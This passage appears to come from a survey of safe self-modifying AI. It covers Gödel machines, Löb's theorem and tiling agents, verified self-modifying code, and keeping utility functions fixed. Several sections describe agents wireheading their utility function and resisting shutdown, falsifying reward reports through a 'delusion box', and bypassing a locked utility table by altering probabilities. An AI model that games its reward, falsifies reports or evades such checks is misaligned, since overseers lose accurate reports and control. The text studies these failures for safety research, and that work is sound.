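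### The undecidability objection

Some critics think computability theory rules out any working checker of this kind. They usually cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

The purchasing agent example shows why. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program would ever order anything above $100. For any program M, we could write a new program that first runs M to the end and then orders a $150 chair. The new program breaks the limit exactly when M eventually stops. The algorithm could therefore tell whether any given program eventually stops, which is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it.

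One of Schmidhuber's two replies is that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is true but of limited help, because a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far too many to check one by one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* similarly argues that safety is decidable for any fixed finite system, but that the worst cases are computationally intractable.

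The other reply is much stronger. A Gödel machine does not have to decide whether every rewrite is useful, because it adopts only the ones it can prove useful. Given the program that runs M and then buys a chair, a safety checker of this kind looks for a proof that M never stops. If it does not find one within its time limit, it rejects the program. The rejection may be a mistake, since M might run forever, but no unsafe program gets through. Rice's theorem allows such a checker, because it rules out only those that always halt and are right about both acceptances and rejections.

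*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence* extends the objection to systems that change. If self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its safety status will survive the next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because keeping the same status after the next change is a property of what the program computes. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

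That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a particular program can still have a proof. The purchasing agent can keep changing how it compares suppliers forever, and its certificate still holds because each new version provably pays only through the guarded function.

According to the paper itself, the theorem may not apply if designers limit the system to a fixed set of permitted changes. The paper also discusses requiring the system to supply a proof before it acts. This keeps the checker fast but blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The paper describes this as a partial remedy because re-checking carries no general guarantee of correctness. If the checker is sound, however, its only possible mistakes are unnecessary refusals.

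The paper also argues that one general AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, since the supervisor would need a supervisor too. A proof checker avoids this regress. It only has to confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, so it can be a small fixed program, much simpler than the system whose rewrites it checks. The Gödel machine gives up part of this advantage by making its checker modifiable.

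The remaining part of the objection is a real trade-off. If "general" means free to make any computable change, no system with a checker is general. How much a proof requirement limits the machine in practice depends on how many useful rewrites have proofs that the machine can find.

Some improvements have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time has to pass up some real improvements. Other improvements have proofs that are too long for the machine to find with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber plays down this loss by arguing that humans could not do much without a proof either. His argument is unconvincing because engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after testing them.

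Refusing a rewrite can also be unsafe. If the machine has a dangerous bug and cannot prove that a patch would help, it keeps the bug, even if its proof checker is sound.

Small rewrites are the most promising. Schmidhuber observes that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. The proof only has to show that making the change is better than not making it, so it may be easy even if nobody can calculate the total utility of either option.

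### Attempts to build one

No one has built a complete Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described one attempt in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His system, Sleight, lets a running program inspect and change its own code, variables and list of unfinished function calls. Sleight divides execution into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave a program on an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine it ran on.

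Steunebrink regarded self-inspection at any time as a solved problem, but the work on proofs was unfinished. The system still needed a formal description of how its own instructions behave, written in a program it could run, and Löb's theorem was a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they usually rely on the assumption that what they reason about doesn't change. Here they would have to reason about running code that included the prover itself and had limited time and memory.

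By 2016 Steunebrink was working on a different approach. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) quotes the reasons, which are that designers cannot fully describe the environment or foresee where the agent will end up, and that the agent will lack the resources to act optimally. The new systems would make small, reversible changes without proving anything first, test them against experience, and slowly phase in those that worked. They would also have built-in drives they could not delete, though *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* concedes that careful programming cannot stop a system from getting around its drives by altering its own hardware.

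Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof requirement for a similar reason and tested rewrites on coding benchmarks instead. They think most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proven beneficial. For example, whether an extra tool for running tests helps a coding agent depends on how the agent's language model was trained and what task it faces, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

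A Gödel machine can reason about probabilities, so uncertainty alone does not rule out a proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof. To prove that the testing tool helps, the machine would need axioms that let it derive how a large neural network will respond to the tool, and nobody knows how to write them. Theorem provers have improved enormously since Schmidhuber's paper, which makes proofs easier to find, but a better prover cannot supply missing axioms.

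Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate that has a small, controlled chance of being wrong. They also abandon Schmidhuber's idea that the machine may rewrite everything. In their system, the evaluator, the acceptance rule and the record of the error allowed so far are in a protected layer that rewrites cannot change.

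## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

An agent that adopts changes only on proof will eventually consider building a successor that also acts only on proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied such agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted each agent to approve another much like itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the most direct version, the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

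### Approving an agent of the same kind

Suppose the purchasing agent has no separate checker. It takes an action only after finding a proof that the action is safe, and otherwise does nothing. The proofs use a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. Let S(a) mean "action a never leads to an order above $100" and □S(a) mean "T proves S(a)". Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first find a proof that building it is safe, and that proof has to cover everything the successor will later do.

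The agent cannot check each of the successor's future orders in advance, because if it could work them all out, it would have little reason to build a better buyer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor whose choices it cannot predict, by reasoning about the successor's general properties. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report by Fallenstein and Soares, treats reliable reasoning about future versions as one part of keeping a self-improving AI aligned with human interests.

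Here the general property is the successor's rule for acting. The natural argument runs as follows:

1. The successor takes an action a only if it has found a proof of S(a) in T. The agent can confirm this by reading the successor's code, so T proves "if the successor takes a, then □S(a)".
2. To approve the successor, T must prove "if the successor takes a, then S(a)" for every action a.
3. Getting from line 1 to line 2 requires □S(a) → S(a), which means "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe".
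4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(a) → S(a) only if T already proves S(a).
5. The argument therefore works only if T already proves that every possible action is safe, including buying a $150 chair. A theory whose theorems are all true cannot prove that.

T proves that buying the chair is unsafe, because 150 is more than 100. The successor would buy it only if T also proved the purchase safe, in which case T would be inconsistent. To be sure that the successor won't buy the chair, the agent therefore has to prove that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's result is a special case of Löb's. Löb's theorem also covers actions that T can prove neither safe nor unsafe.

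### Why the theorem is true

The proof of Löb's theorem starts by assuming that T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ. Gödel's technique for self-reference provides a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. T can reason about its own proofs. If T proves ψ, then it also proves □ψ → φ, and if it proves □ψ as well, it proves φ. So T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
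2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so whenever T proves something, it can also prove that it does. So T proves □ψ → □□ψ.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give □ψ → □φ.
4. The assumption □φ → φ turns this into □ψ → φ.
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ.
6. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. With line 4, it proves φ.

The proof uses very little that is specific to mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same steps to knowledge and belief. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacement logics for agents that reason about themselves. Any such replacement has to drop or weaken something the six lines above rely on.

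An obvious repair is to add □S(a) → S(a) to T as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares show that one can construct a theory that contains this kind of axiom about itself for every statement, but that the theory is inconsistent. Every statement can be proved in an inconsistent theory, so the agent could prove that buying the chair is safe and buy it.

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, their code guarantees that if the proof system T proves they both cooperate, they do. T can prove this conditional from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. The copies cooperate because this proof exists. The result also holds for copies that search only for proofs up to some length, if the limit is large enough,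 so Löb's theorem still matters for machines with limited time.

### A chain of three theories

A theory can safely contain axioms about the soundness of a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". Let T₂ be T₁ plus the corresponding axioms for T₁. None of these theories has such axioms about itself.

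Agent A₂ uses T₂ and wants to build A₁, which will take an action only if T₁ proves it safe. T₂ has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. So T₂ proves that all of A₁'s actions will be safe, and A₂ builds A₁. The proof covers A₁'s decision to build a successor, because that is one of A₁'s actions.

A₁ then builds A₀, which uses T₀, by the same argument. A₀ can still buy supplies, but it cannot approve another agent that uses T₀. It could approve one that uses a much weaker theory, such as ordinary arithmetic, but this only postpones the end of the chain. Three theories allow two replacements, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example that starts at T₇ and allows seven.

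Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand replacements. An agent that rewrote itself once a minute would use them up in less than 17 hours, and even a rewrite that only sped up a subroutine would use one. Each successor also has a weaker theory than its predecessor, so it can prove less. This hardly matters for buying stationery, which needs far less mathematics than ZFC provides, but it could matter for an agent that does mathematical research. Logicians can number theories past all the whole numbers with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the agent would still run out of replacements.

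### Keeping the same theory

Fallenstein proposed parametric polymorphism, a method that lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. It also has an axiom that if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. Each agent acts only if it can prove that no order will exceed $100 in the next κ steps.

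When κ = 3, the parent needs to prove that steps 1, 2 and 3 are safe. It can check step 1 directly. The successor takes over at step 2 and acts only on a proof that the next κ steps are safe. The axiom turns this into a guarantee for κ − 1 = 2 steps, which are steps 2 and 3. With the direct check of step 1, this covers all three steps, and the same argument works for any other value of κ.

A person who accepts the theory for every value of κ can conclude that the agents will be safe for any number of steps, but the agents themselves can prove safety for only κ steps because they cannot treat their successors' proofs as fully correct. The method also requires a goal that divides into steps.

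Another possibility is an infinite chain of theories, each of which proves that the next one is right. Unlike the chain from T₂ to T₀, this chain has no last theory. It has to avoid a problem that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button at some time, however late. At each step it can press the button or wait, and it presses unless it can prove that waiting is just as good. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will do so later. It concludes that the button will be pressed eventually in both cases, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

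The error is inferring "I will press it later" from "I will have a proof that I press it later". This inference again has the form □φ → φ. An agent that uses ZFC cannot make it about its own proofs, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. The obstacle that prevents harmless rewrites therefore also keeps the agent from procrastinating, and any way around it has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

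An infinite chain can do this if each theory only has to prove the next one right about certain statements. Fallenstein constructed such a chain, in which every theorem is true and each theory proves that the next is right about statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check each case. For example, ψ(ℓ) can be "no order up to order number ℓ exceeds $100", so an agent could preserve the spending limit through any number of rewrites.

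"The agent eventually presses the button" does not have this form. If every theory in the chain also trusted the next one about such claims, each agent could prove that a later agent would press the button, and none would ever press it, so all the theories would have proved something false.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the permitted form also covers some utility functions. If later rewards count for less, the rewards beyond any cutoff can add only a limited amount. For example, suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts 90% as much as the previous step's. The total is then at most 10, and the steps after the first 50 add at most about 0.05. A program can therefore compare two plans at every cutoff while allowing for the largest possible remainder.

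*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes two earlier constructions of infinite chains of agents in which no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. Endless rewriting is therefore possible in principle, but these agents change their theory at every generation, and designers have to express their safety property in a form that the chain supports.

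### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so some researchers have tried agents that reason with probabilities instead. But an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly faces a similar paradox. Let G be the sentence "the agent's probability for G is below 0.5". If the agent gives G a probability of 0.4, it knows that G is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.6, it knows that G is false and should give it 0.

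In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a way around the problem: the agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but never exactly. It can then give G a probability of 0.5 while remaining unsure whether the true figure is very slightly lower. This lets the agent reason about its own beliefs without contradiction, but no real computer could run the system. Fallenstein and Soares also report that the system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

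Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable but extremely slow method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It updates those probabilities as it has more time to compute. The method resembles a betting market, with its probabilities set so that no bettor with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

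One consequence is a form of self-trust. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability of φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Then, roughly,

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Conditional on later giving φ a probability above 90%, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of about 90% or more. It can therefore rely on its later, better-informed beliefs without knowing what they will be. This nearly satisfies the Vingean principle.

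However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large n and leaves open how good the beliefs are on any particular day. It also covers beliefs, not the decisions a successor makes. "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" (2018), included in the forum list *tiling agents*, attempts to extend the result to decisions.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) approach the problem through decision theory. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, because paying then only loses money. Before the toss, however, the same agent has a motive to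 rewrite itself into one that pays, because doing so gains it an average of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

Updateless decision theory removes this motive by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that if only outward behaviour affects utility, an updateless agent that chooses all of its responses together never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could behave the same way without the modification. They consider this result unsatisfying because a real agent cannot work out every future decision in one calculation.

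A more realistic version makes one choice at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory, and chooses again. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability q, it expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) from red, so it presses green only if q is above one third. A pessimistic agent may therefore end up with $5 instead of $10, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

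Demski and colleagues' main theorem assumes that these coordination problems do not arise. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, but not what they will be. Under several further assumptions, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. One is that each modification changes only one future response and cannot trigger other modifications. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

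They call their results sketches and say that tiling theorems are still far from practical use as guidance. They hope to replace the strongest assumptions with an improved form of logical induction, but its early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for commitments made in advance. Even a complete theorem would guarantee less than the invariants in earlier sections. An agent that does not strictly prefer to remove its spending limit may still be indifferent to removing it, or remove it by mistake. Designers would need a separate check to prevent the removal.

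### A checker that stays the same

The obstacle arises for agents that judge a successor by everything it will do. The purchasing company's original checker avoids it by confirming only concrete facts about the payment function and its key. Confirming those facts doesn't require any claim about what T proves, and no version of the agent has to prove that the checker will be right.

People still have to establish that the checker is sound, but they can do this once, from outside the system, using any mathematics they accept. Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness, but T can still be sound, and a stronger theory can still prove that it is. An engineer who reasons in T₁ can certify a checker that uses T₀, and the checker can then approve a million rewrites while still using T₀.

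In George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997), the recipient of a program first publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only the memory assigned to them. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The recipient's checker works out from the program what the proof has to establish, checks each line of the proof, and only then lets the program run. Since the checker doesn't need to trust the supplier, the supplier could be an earlier version of the same system.

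Programs that change their own code can also be verified. Verification usually relies on Hoare logic, which proves statements of the form "if this is true before the command runs, that will be true afterwards". Earlier methods assumed that the code in memory stays fixed. *Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) drops this assumption and treats instructions as ordinary data. A proof about an instruction then has to include which bytes are stored at its address, and it handles a change to those bytes like any other change to memory.

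They combined this with separation logic, which describes different regions of memory separately. A proof about one region stays valid when the program changes another, so rewriting the purchasing agent's price comparison would not require a new proof about its payment function. Shao and colleagues proved their method sound in the proof assistant Coq and used it to verify a series of realistic programs, none of which has to prove that Coq is sound. The programs run on ordinary x86 hardware or in a simulator.

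*Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) extends this kind of checking to machine code that changes some of its own instructions. It verifies a toy program in detail and outlines a proof for a realistic hot patcher, software that repairs another program while that program is running. Engineers still have to write such proofs for particular programs, a practical limit unrelated to Löb's theorem.

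An agent without a separate checker can also avoid the obstacle if it only tries to preserve a rule. It can require every successor to act only on proofs in T and to impose the same requirement on its own successors. It can confirm that a successor follows this rule by reading its code, without proving that everything the rule permits is safe. Weaver suggests another arrangement, in which the successor only looks for proofs and passes them to the original agent, which checks them and takes the actions itself. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

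The reply is convincing for any system whose designers can state a concrete safety property and are willing to leave the checker unchanged. For example, an agent that buys office supplies gives up little by accepting a fixed spending rule.

### When the checker has to improve

A fixed checker can become a bottleneck. If Weaver's successor finds a thousand useful actions a second, the original agent has to check a thousand proofs a second. The company may then want the system to design a faster checker.

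Löb's theorem need not prevent a system from replacing its proof checker. The system can prove that whenever the new checker accepts a rewrite, the old one would have accepted it too, given enough time. To do this, it only has to compare the outputs of two programs, not prove that either is right. The engineers' original argument for the old checker then also covers the new one. A new checker can even accept shorter proofs, as long as the system can show how to expand each of them into a proof the old checker would accept.

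The difficulty returns when the new checker must accept proofs that the old one could not. Suppose its theory adds new axioms to T. T cannot prove this larger theory consistent, because it would then also prove its own consistency, since any contradiction in T is also a contradiction in the larger theory. The old checker can therefore approve a faster checker but not, on these grounds, a stronger one.

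The purchasing agent might also have reason to adopt a new axiom about the world, such as that a certain supplier always bills in dollars. Past invoices can support this assumption, but T cannot derive it from axioms that do not mention the supplier. If T contains a false axiom, its checker may reject the correction. In either case, someone has to judge the change by a standard other than proof in T, and the guarantee then depends on that judgement.

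The old checker may also not fit the design of some successors. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving AI might spread itself over many computers, with no single program acting as the agent. Checking that the payment function is unchanged may mean little in a system built so differently. The agent would have to judge the successor by its effects, and if the successor also acts on proofs in T, the agent again needs □S(a) → S(a).

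*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies related limits on systems that must verify each improvement. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use a complete description of itself. The standard construction is a program that runs the checker on itself, behaves badly if the checker accepts it, and behaves well otherwise. A sound checker has to reject this program, which then behaves well, so the checker has rejected a harmless change. A more powerful checker would reject fewer harmless programs, but someone could write a program of this kind for it too.

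### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares think it does. In their model, an untrusted component called the suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is invalid. A Gödel machine works in much the same way, except that its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine and continue searching.

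Suppose the machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. To prove that the rewrite is useful, it would naturally argue that the new machine will make only useful changes, because the new machine will have proved each change useful. That argument needs □φ → φ, the principle that if the theory proves φ, then φ is true. The machine could instead restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but this would produce a descending chain, with each theory weaker than the last.

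Fallenstein and Soares identify a further problem with the fallback. The machine's target theorem is that a rewrite is better than continuing to search, so proving it requires working out how well the machine would do if it continued. But the machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could later find a "proof" in favour of any program and might, by luck, install the best one possible. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

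A defender can answer that the target theorem only compares two futures, and that later rewrites may affect both equally. For example, a rewrite might make a price-comparison routine faster without changing the proof searcher's schedule. The searcher will then find any later rewrite, lucky or disastrous, at the same moment whether or not the machine installs the faster routine. The two futures differ only in the money saved until that moment, so the machine can prove that one is better without proving that its theorems are true.

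This works only if the later rewrites do not depend on which routine is installed. Schmidhuber's searcher can read the machine's memory and use its contents in proofs, so it could find different rewrites in the two futures. Designers could prevent this for some routines by keeping them separate from the search, though Schmidhuber wanted all the machine's software to be open to inspection and change.

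The obstacle also does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers the rewrites the machine makes but does not guarantee that it will make any. A machine that cannot prove its successors trustworthy keeps its old software.

That could still be a severe loss, because Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would find a faster proof searcher early on. A faster searcher finds every later rewrite sooner, which helps if those rewrites are good and hurts if they are bad, so their effects no longer cancel out in the comparison. To prove by this route that the faster searcher is worth installing, the machine would need to know that the rewrites it proves useful really are useful.

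## A utility function the agent may not change

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard. Another proposal makes the utility function the invariant. The agent may change how it plans, what it believes and what hardware it runs on, but every version must pursue the same goal.

Designers could try to keep an agent's utility function fixed by locking the code. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions anyway. Like a Gödel machine, such a system judges a rewrite by its current goal, and a later version with a different goal would serve the current one badly. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. If the argument is right, the agent itself checks rewrites for changes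 to its utility function.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and can choose any utility function to use at the next step. In a second version, it can choose any policy, the rule that selects its actions, for the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and utility k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

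Suppose the purchasing agent earns 0.6 per step by looking for savings. It discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1. After that it would buy at random, which earns 0.1 per step by the original standard. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
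- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but it predicts that its present policy will keep choosing the actions whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that the rewritten version will choose the actions.

Counting from the next step onwards, the three agents calculate these values:

| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
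|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other plan can look better to it, since 10 is the highest possible value. Their own example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1. It then stops caring about its chess moves. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to switch off. In milder cases, it does not care whether it is switched off.

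The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options, so it may damage itself by accident. Designers tend to build this kind of agent when they assume its actions can affect only the outside world. A Mars rover built this way might drive into a rock and wreck its own computer.

Only the realistic agent refuses the command for the reason Omohundro gave. It has to foresee what the rewrite will do and judge the result by its current goal.

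### What the 2016 theorem assumes

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof is again by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent considers a new one that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting the new policy would lower its expected utility at least slightly. Keeping the current policy would avoid this loss, so an optimal agent never makes the change.

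Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that choose at random between equally good options. These policies may still modify themselves, but only in ways that are no worse according to the original utility function. A new policy can also contain bad responses to situations that the agent's choices will never lead to.

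The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always takes an action with exactly the highest expected utility.
- It knows what each self-modification will do.
- Its beliefs and utility function are "modification-independent", so a rewrite affects what it observes and how it scores the result only through the actions that follow.
- Nobody else can change the agent.

The third assumption fails when others can read the agent's code. Suppose a box of toner is worth $100 to the company and costs the supplier $70. The agent accepts any price below $100, so a supplier who has read its code asks $99. If the agent rewrote its utility function to reject any price above $80, the supplier would ask $80 and the company would save $20 instead of $1. The agent would therefore serve its original goal better by changing that goal. The theorem excludes this case because the price the agent sees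 depends directly on the rewrite.

Designers could instead drop part of this assumption and make the utility function penalize every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider such a penalty unnecessary for a realistic agent. The penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as a faster way to compute the same decisions, and it may be hard to write one that exempts only those changes.

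### Changing the evidence instead of the goal

A realistic chess agent could keep its utility function unchanged and hack the chess program to report wins, much as a Gödel machine might falsify its savings reports. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out.

Ring and Orseau studied this kind of tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave idealized agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own inputs in any way it likes. They compared an agent that seeks reward, one that seeks a set goal, one that tries to predict its inputs correctly and one that seeks knowledge. The box undermined the first three. An agent that is rewarded through an input can set that input to its maximum, and an agent that wants correct predictions can feed itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaved as intended, because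 it learns nothing new from inputs it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. The invariant was misspecified, because the agent protected its code without doing anything useful with it.

Omohundro had predicted that agents would protect both their utility functions and their "utility measurement systems" from corruption. That makes sense for an agent whose goal concerns the outside world, because false readings would make it worse at achieving that goal. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is the reading itself, because it loses nothing by falsifying the reading.

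### Agents that optimize imperfectly

No real agent can find exactly the best action in a complicated environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore drop the theorem's assumption of exact optimization and keep modification-independence. Their agent is an ε-optimizer, which means that its initial choice may be worse than the best one by up to ε. They prove that by step t, its self-modifications may have cost it as much as

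min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

in expected future utility, compared with going back to its original policy.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent makes its first choice. The agent may overlook any loss up to ε, so it can accept a rewrite that loses ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 after 22 more steps and about 1 after 44. After 66 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could achieve.

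A single bad rewrite can make the purchasing agent permanently useless. Suppose it considers a new version that will work perfectly for 66 steps and then never do anything useful again. Discounted to the first step, the lost value is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept the rewrite. An exact optimizer would reject it because even a tiny loss makes the rewrite worse than the alternative. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 could accept the same failure only if the new version worked for about 917 steps first.

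If the designers really care that little about the distant future, they have lost at most 0.01 by their own standard. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to discount because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, while still wanting the agent to work well later. The result is serious for such designers, but it describes the worst case and does not show that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast or at all.

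Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimize exactly but have flawed knowledge. These agents can lose a lot, but self-modification does not make the loss grow. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, an agent with γ = 0.9 can lose up to 0.2. If its beliefs are wrong by up to one percentage point, it can lose up to about 1.65 out of 10. Such an agent keeps making the best choices by its own slightly mistaken standard, and it rejects any rewrite that it judges would make those choices worse. If it also optimizes imperfectly, the loss can again grow exponentially.

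Telling the agent about its own limits might make it more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues are not sure this would work, because the agent's reasoning about its limits would contain the same kind of error. Their model leaves out people who can correct the agent, and they present the result as a reason to do much more research on such correction.

### Frozen utilities and changing probabilities

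Designers who do not trust the agent to protect its goal may lock the code that stores the utility function. Yudkowsky has pointed out that the locked code may stop controlling what the agent does. An agent chooses by multiplying utilities by probabilities, so a change in the probabilities can alter its behaviour as much as a change in the utilities.

Suppose a safe act is worth 1. A risky act is worth 2 if all goes well and −100 if it causes a catastrophe. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the risky act is worth

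0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1,

so the agent chooses the safe act. Now a rewrite speeds up its forecasting code by treating rare events crudely, and the agent's estimate falls to 0.1%. The risky act is now worth

0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.9,

and the agent chooses it. If the real chance is still 5%, each such choice costs 4.1 units on average compared with the safe act. The utility table still contains 1, 2 and −100, so a checker that compares the table with the original finds no change.

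The decision switches at a probability of 1/102, or just under 1%. Designers could therefore forbid the agent to set the probability of catastrophe below 1%. At that floor the risky act is worth 0.98, so the agent still prefers the safe one. But the floor would also block acts that really are safe, and it covers only the catastrophes the designers thought to list. Designers cannot freeze all the probabilities, because then the agent could not learn. Locking the learning method would still leave the agent open to misleading data, such as purchase records from which staff had removed every dangerous product.

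Any other part of the program that can trigger an action directly could also bypass the table, so it needs an invariant too. Yudkowsky thinks a ban on editing the utility function should be unnecessary unless something odd is going on in the design. In the example, a realistic agent that still believed in the 5% risk and understood the new forecasting code would reject it, because it could foresee the bad choices that would follow. An agent that did not understand the code could still install it despite the lock.

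### When the goal's concepts disappear

Sometimes an agent adopts a better model of the world, but its goal no longer makes sense in that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the kinds of things the model contains. Suppose an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, the old function has nothing to apply to. Nobody has changed the goal, but the agent cannot use it until someone or something translates it into the new model's terms.

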